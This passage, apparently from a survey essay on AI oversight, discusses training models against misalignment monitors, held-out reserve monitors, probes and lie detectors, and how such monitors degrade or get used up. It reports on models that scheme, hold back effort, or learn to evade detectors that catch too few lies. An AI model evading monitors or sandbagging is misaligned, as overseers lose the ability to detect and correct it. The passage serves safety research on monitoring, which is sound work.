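Here that gives 1 + 3/5 = 1.6, so training must fix all three. With two good models, six detected schemers and two undetected ones, R would have to be at least 4. The more schemers a monitor finds across different runs, the more cautious the developer should be about training against it.

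Nobody can measure R directly, because it depends on schemers that haven't been detected. The post suggests training against some monitors and testing with others that seem unrelated. A commenter doubts that enough unrelated monitors exist and recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible. The author replies that this isn't always practical for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as a model holding back effort, because seeing them repeatedly is of little use.

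Discarding flagged models also has problems. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that a company may be able to discard only a few runs that cost billions of dollars each, and that runs by the same team aren't independent. Suppose the team's methods are equally likely to produce 80% good models or 20%, and the monitor catches 60% of bad models and never flags a good one. On average, half the models are good, as in the ten-run example, and 29% of those that pass are bad. But if the monitor flags the first run, the chance that the team has the worse methods rises from 50% to 80%, and if the next run passes, it has a 46% chance of being bad.

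The same post therefore recommends using failed runs to identify bad methods, instead of just repeating training until a run passes. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise describes detectors as useful for studying which methods prevent misalignment, and more so the more robust they are.

### Monitors in reserve

A developer could train on some monitors and never train on others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports this compromise, arguing that losing one monitor is tolerable while other reliable ones are kept out of training. It cites a study by the research group FAR in which models became mostly honest when a lie detector caught more than about 80% of lies, and mostly learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than 70%. The survey even considers it plausible that developers could train on every monitor if the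 set were diverse enough. Developers who did so would have no untrained-on monitor left for checking whether the set was diverse enough.

Goodfire proposes dividing the tools by how much compute they need. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, whereas a test before release can use slow, compute-intensive tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. McGrath acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how different the two sets can be.

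Keeping a monitor's scores out of the reward doesn't by itself make the monitor separate. Kokotajlo's standard is that developers must not train on the reserve monitor or anything remotely similar. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), a post by researchers at Aether Research, endorses this standard and distinguishes two kinds of independence. A reserve monitor may catch misbehavior that the training monitor misses, and it may stay accurate when developers train on that monitor. A reserve monitor can have the first kind of independence at the start and still lack the second.

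In small experiments with one model and one task, the Aether researchers found that training against one monitor sometimes also weakened others that were not used in training. They recommend that developers have evidence or a theoretical reason to expect a reserve monitor to remain effective.

How developers train on one probe may also affect the probes they hold in reserve. Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every hundred steps than about training against a fixed one, because repeated refitting may push the model toward representations that no probe can read easily. Fel and colleagues saw this effect in a small artificial network but found little sign of it in language models.

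Repeated use weakens the evidence from a reserve monitor even if the monitor stays equally accurate. Suppose a training method produces only bad models, and the monitor misses 10% of them. A developer who retrains after every failure and stops at the first pass has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

chance of accepting a bad model within ten attempts. If the developer also uses each result to decide what to change next, the search starts to favor whatever the monitor misses, and its accuracy can fall too. Checking several times during a run improves the chance of noticing a decline, but the Aether researchers warn that it can easily turn into optimizing for the reserve monitor.

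A company can also use up its reserve monitor by mistake, as Anthropic and OpenAI risked doing when their graders saw reasoning that was meant to stay out of the reward. Redwood Research argues that accurate measurements are crucial for any company that plans to rely on safety evaluations while AI advances rapidly. A company can test a reserve monitor against independent labels without using it up, as long as nobody uses the result to change the policy or choose between models.
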